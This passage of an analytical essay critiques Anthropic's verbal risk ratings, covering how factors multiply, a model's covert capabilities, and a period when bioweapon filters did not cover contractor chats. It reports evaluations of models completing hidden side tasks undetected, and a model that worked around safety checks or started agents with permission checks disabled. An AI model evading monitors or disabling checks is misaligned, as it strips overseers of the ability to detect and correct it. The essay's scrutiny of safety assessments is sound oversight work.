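Invented figures show why this matters. Suppose "very low" means below 1%, and a company estimates the risk at 0.1% if its safety argument is sound and 10% if it is flawed. With a 2% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is about 0.3%, or "very low". If incidents then raise the chance of a flaw to 15%, the overall risk rises to about 1.6%, or "low", although the estimate based on a sound argument is still 0.1%.

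A second company has a 2% chance that its argument is flawed, but its risk is 1.4% even if the argument is sound. Its overall risk is also about 1.6%, so it gets the same rating. The first company should study the incidents to find out whether its argument still holds, while the second should improve its safeguards. A board that saw only the rating "low" would not know which of these to fund.

Anthropic's February rating for new types of weapon was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", so readers could at least see that the level was in doubt. The equivalent in August would have been "low, mainly because we are less certain than before".

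### Multiplying factors that have only words

In April Anthropic split the assessment into how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely such an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. In August it used a more elaborate scheme.

It first set aside harm by routes it had not listed and harm from models that someone had deliberately made misaligned, and argued that both risks were low. It then divided the remaining risk into three kinds. Known misalignment is behaviour the company has already observed. The other two kinds are severe and as yet unknown. One would be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, and the other would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is

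probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic attached these words to the factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Known | Probability high; expected harm low; unprevented share low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Probability very low; unprevented share somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some contexts | Expected harm low; unprevented share low |

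This breakdown makes it easier to see which claims Anthropic is relying on and to dispute them separately. Anthropic has already seen misalignment, so it cannot claim that misalignment is improbable. It argues instead that the harm would be small and that safeguards would usually prevent it. It is less sure that it would stop a model that was misaligned everywhere, so it relies on such a model being very unlikely.

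But multiplying verbal ratings doesn't give a definite result, because readers can assign different numbers to the same word. Suppose known misalignment has a probability close to 100%, and "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, both for the unprevented share and for the expected harm as a fraction of a full catastrophe. A reader who takes "low" to mean 1% both times gets a product of about 0.01%, while a reader who takes it to mean 10% gets about 1%, a hundred times as much. Both agree with every rating in the first row, but the first could call the result "very low" and the second "low".

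The harm factor is also a problem because harm needs a unit, whereas a probability and a share are both fractions. Without a unit, "low" harm could mean an expensive mistake or a small fraction of the worst disaster imaginable. If "low" means the same thing throughout, the product of several low factors should be lower than "low". Readers therefore cannot simply derive Anthropic's overall rating from the ratings of the parts.

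The factors are also related. Anthropic's central claim in August was that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without getting caught. Many of its other claims depend on this one. Observing no misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it, unless models can hide it. In that case, both this evidence and the safeguards that rely on noticing misbehaviour lose much of their value.

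For example, suppose the chance of pervasive misalignment is 0.5% and safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of the harm. The product is 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the models can hide after all, which would raise the figures to 5% and 80% and their product to 4%. The weighted average of the two products is about 0.5%, five times the original figure. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying would give only about 0.25%, because that method ignores that both factors get worse together.

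In the September system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models. In tests it was among the best models so far at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor. Anthropic still kept the rating at "low" and judged that these abilities did not raise the risk beyond its August assessment. That judgment may be right, but Anthropic gave no figures for the factors behind the rating, so outsiders cannot check how much stronger the covert capabilities could become before the rating had to change.

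The formula is best read as an outline for an argument. To use it as a calculation, Anthropic would need at least a rough range for each factor, and would have to account for the factors all depending on the claim about covert capabilities.

### A safeguard that was not running

In August Anthropic also corrected its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon, because it had discovered that the rating was based on a mistaken belief about its own safeguards.

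In February Anthropic had listed real-time classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous help, among its main protections for its more capable models. The company tested them through red teaming, which included paying outsiders to find ways around them. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations between May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these protections, and April 2026. Anthropic published the February report during this gap, which nobody at the company had noticed.

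ai.rud.is calls the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade", and puts the revised rating no higher than "low". In September Anthropic rated the risk in this category "low, but still not negligible".

Testing the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, because the tests measured only how well they worked where they were running. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 2% of dangerous requests never reach it. About 3% then get through, three times as many as the tests suggest. If the filter were improved to stop 99.9% of the requests it checks, about 2.1% would still get through. Extending the original filter to all conversations would reduce the figure to 1%.

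The real increase in risk may have been small, because contractors are not a random sample of the public and probably few of them wanted a weapon. But Anthropic could only work that out after it knew about the gap. The same fault could affect the example release, because its monitor's detection rate is irrelevant to any conversation the monitor never receives. The company should also measure what share of all conversations the monitor receives.

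The February rating covered only what the assessors had examined, and they had assumed the classifiers were on. A company should therefore list the safeguards a rating depends on and, for each one, say when someone last confirmed that it was running and what share of use it covered.

### Strengths and gaps

The biggest weakness is that the levels are undefined. The February table gives no probability, boundary or time period for any of them. METR's review comes closest to a definition when it suggests that "<1% chance" would be closer to "very low" than "<50% chance" would be, but that is METR's reading, not Anthropic's.

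Anthropic only partly defines severity. In February it wrote that it was prioritising forms of sabotage that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more. A 50% increase would add one percentage point to a likelihood of 2% but ten points to a likelihood of 20%, so the same chance of sabotage could be ten times as harmful in the second case.

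In its September ratings, Anthropic also uses "low" for three very different situations. It considers the misalignment threat applicable to Mythos 5.1. It considers the automated-research threat not applicable, because the model has not crossed the threshold. For known weapons, it assumes as a precaution that the model has the dangerous ability, and relies on safeguards. A director would need to watch different things in each case. For example, the known-weapons rating could rise because a filter fails, and the automated-research rating could rise because a new model is more capable.

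Anthropic reports **evidence confidence** in some documents but does not consistently rate it separately. In the pilot, it was "reasonably confident" in its overall assessment, and in February it added "substantial uncertainty" to one of the four ratings. In August and September, it changed the misalignment rating itself because of doubt.

Triggers exist for some abilities. The doubling test for automated research is a good one because it has a number and the company can measure progress towards it. The April update also has a section on observations that could change the assessment. But as long as "low" and "very low" have no stated boundary, a trigger can't determine exactly when a rating should change from one to the other. Anthropic was right to raise the misalignment rating before it had finished investigating the incidents.

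There is still a good case for Anthropic's approach. The ratings concern events that have never happened, and they rest mostly on judgement. If Anthropic had published "0.07%", readers would have compared that figure with next year's as though someone had measured it. The company also publishes numbers for things it can count. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety checks, or started other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

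Publishing the reasoning at length also makes errors easier to find. METR could show that the staff survey did not support the "very low" rating only because Anthropic had explained how much it relied on the survey. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its filters, and in April it reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of these reports. He changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to release. Like every outside reader, he had to assume that the company had not left out the worst.

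But the August report is 186 pages long, and most people will learn only its ratings. According to The Next Web, most press coverage led with the change from "very low" to "low" and gave less attention to the months without filters, which The Next Web considers more serious. Directors have more time and better access than journalists, but they could easily focus on the rating change too.

Anthropic could keep its reasoning and its words and still give readers a more useful headline. With invented figures, the August rating might have read, "Misalignment: low, meaning a 0.1% to 1% chance of severe sabotage in the next six months. Evidence confidence: low, because we have not finished reviewing the recent incidents." This would not require a precise estimate, on which the pilot reached no agreement. It would require only agreement on where the risk falls relative to two widely spaced limits,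 and "low" already implies a judgement of that kind.
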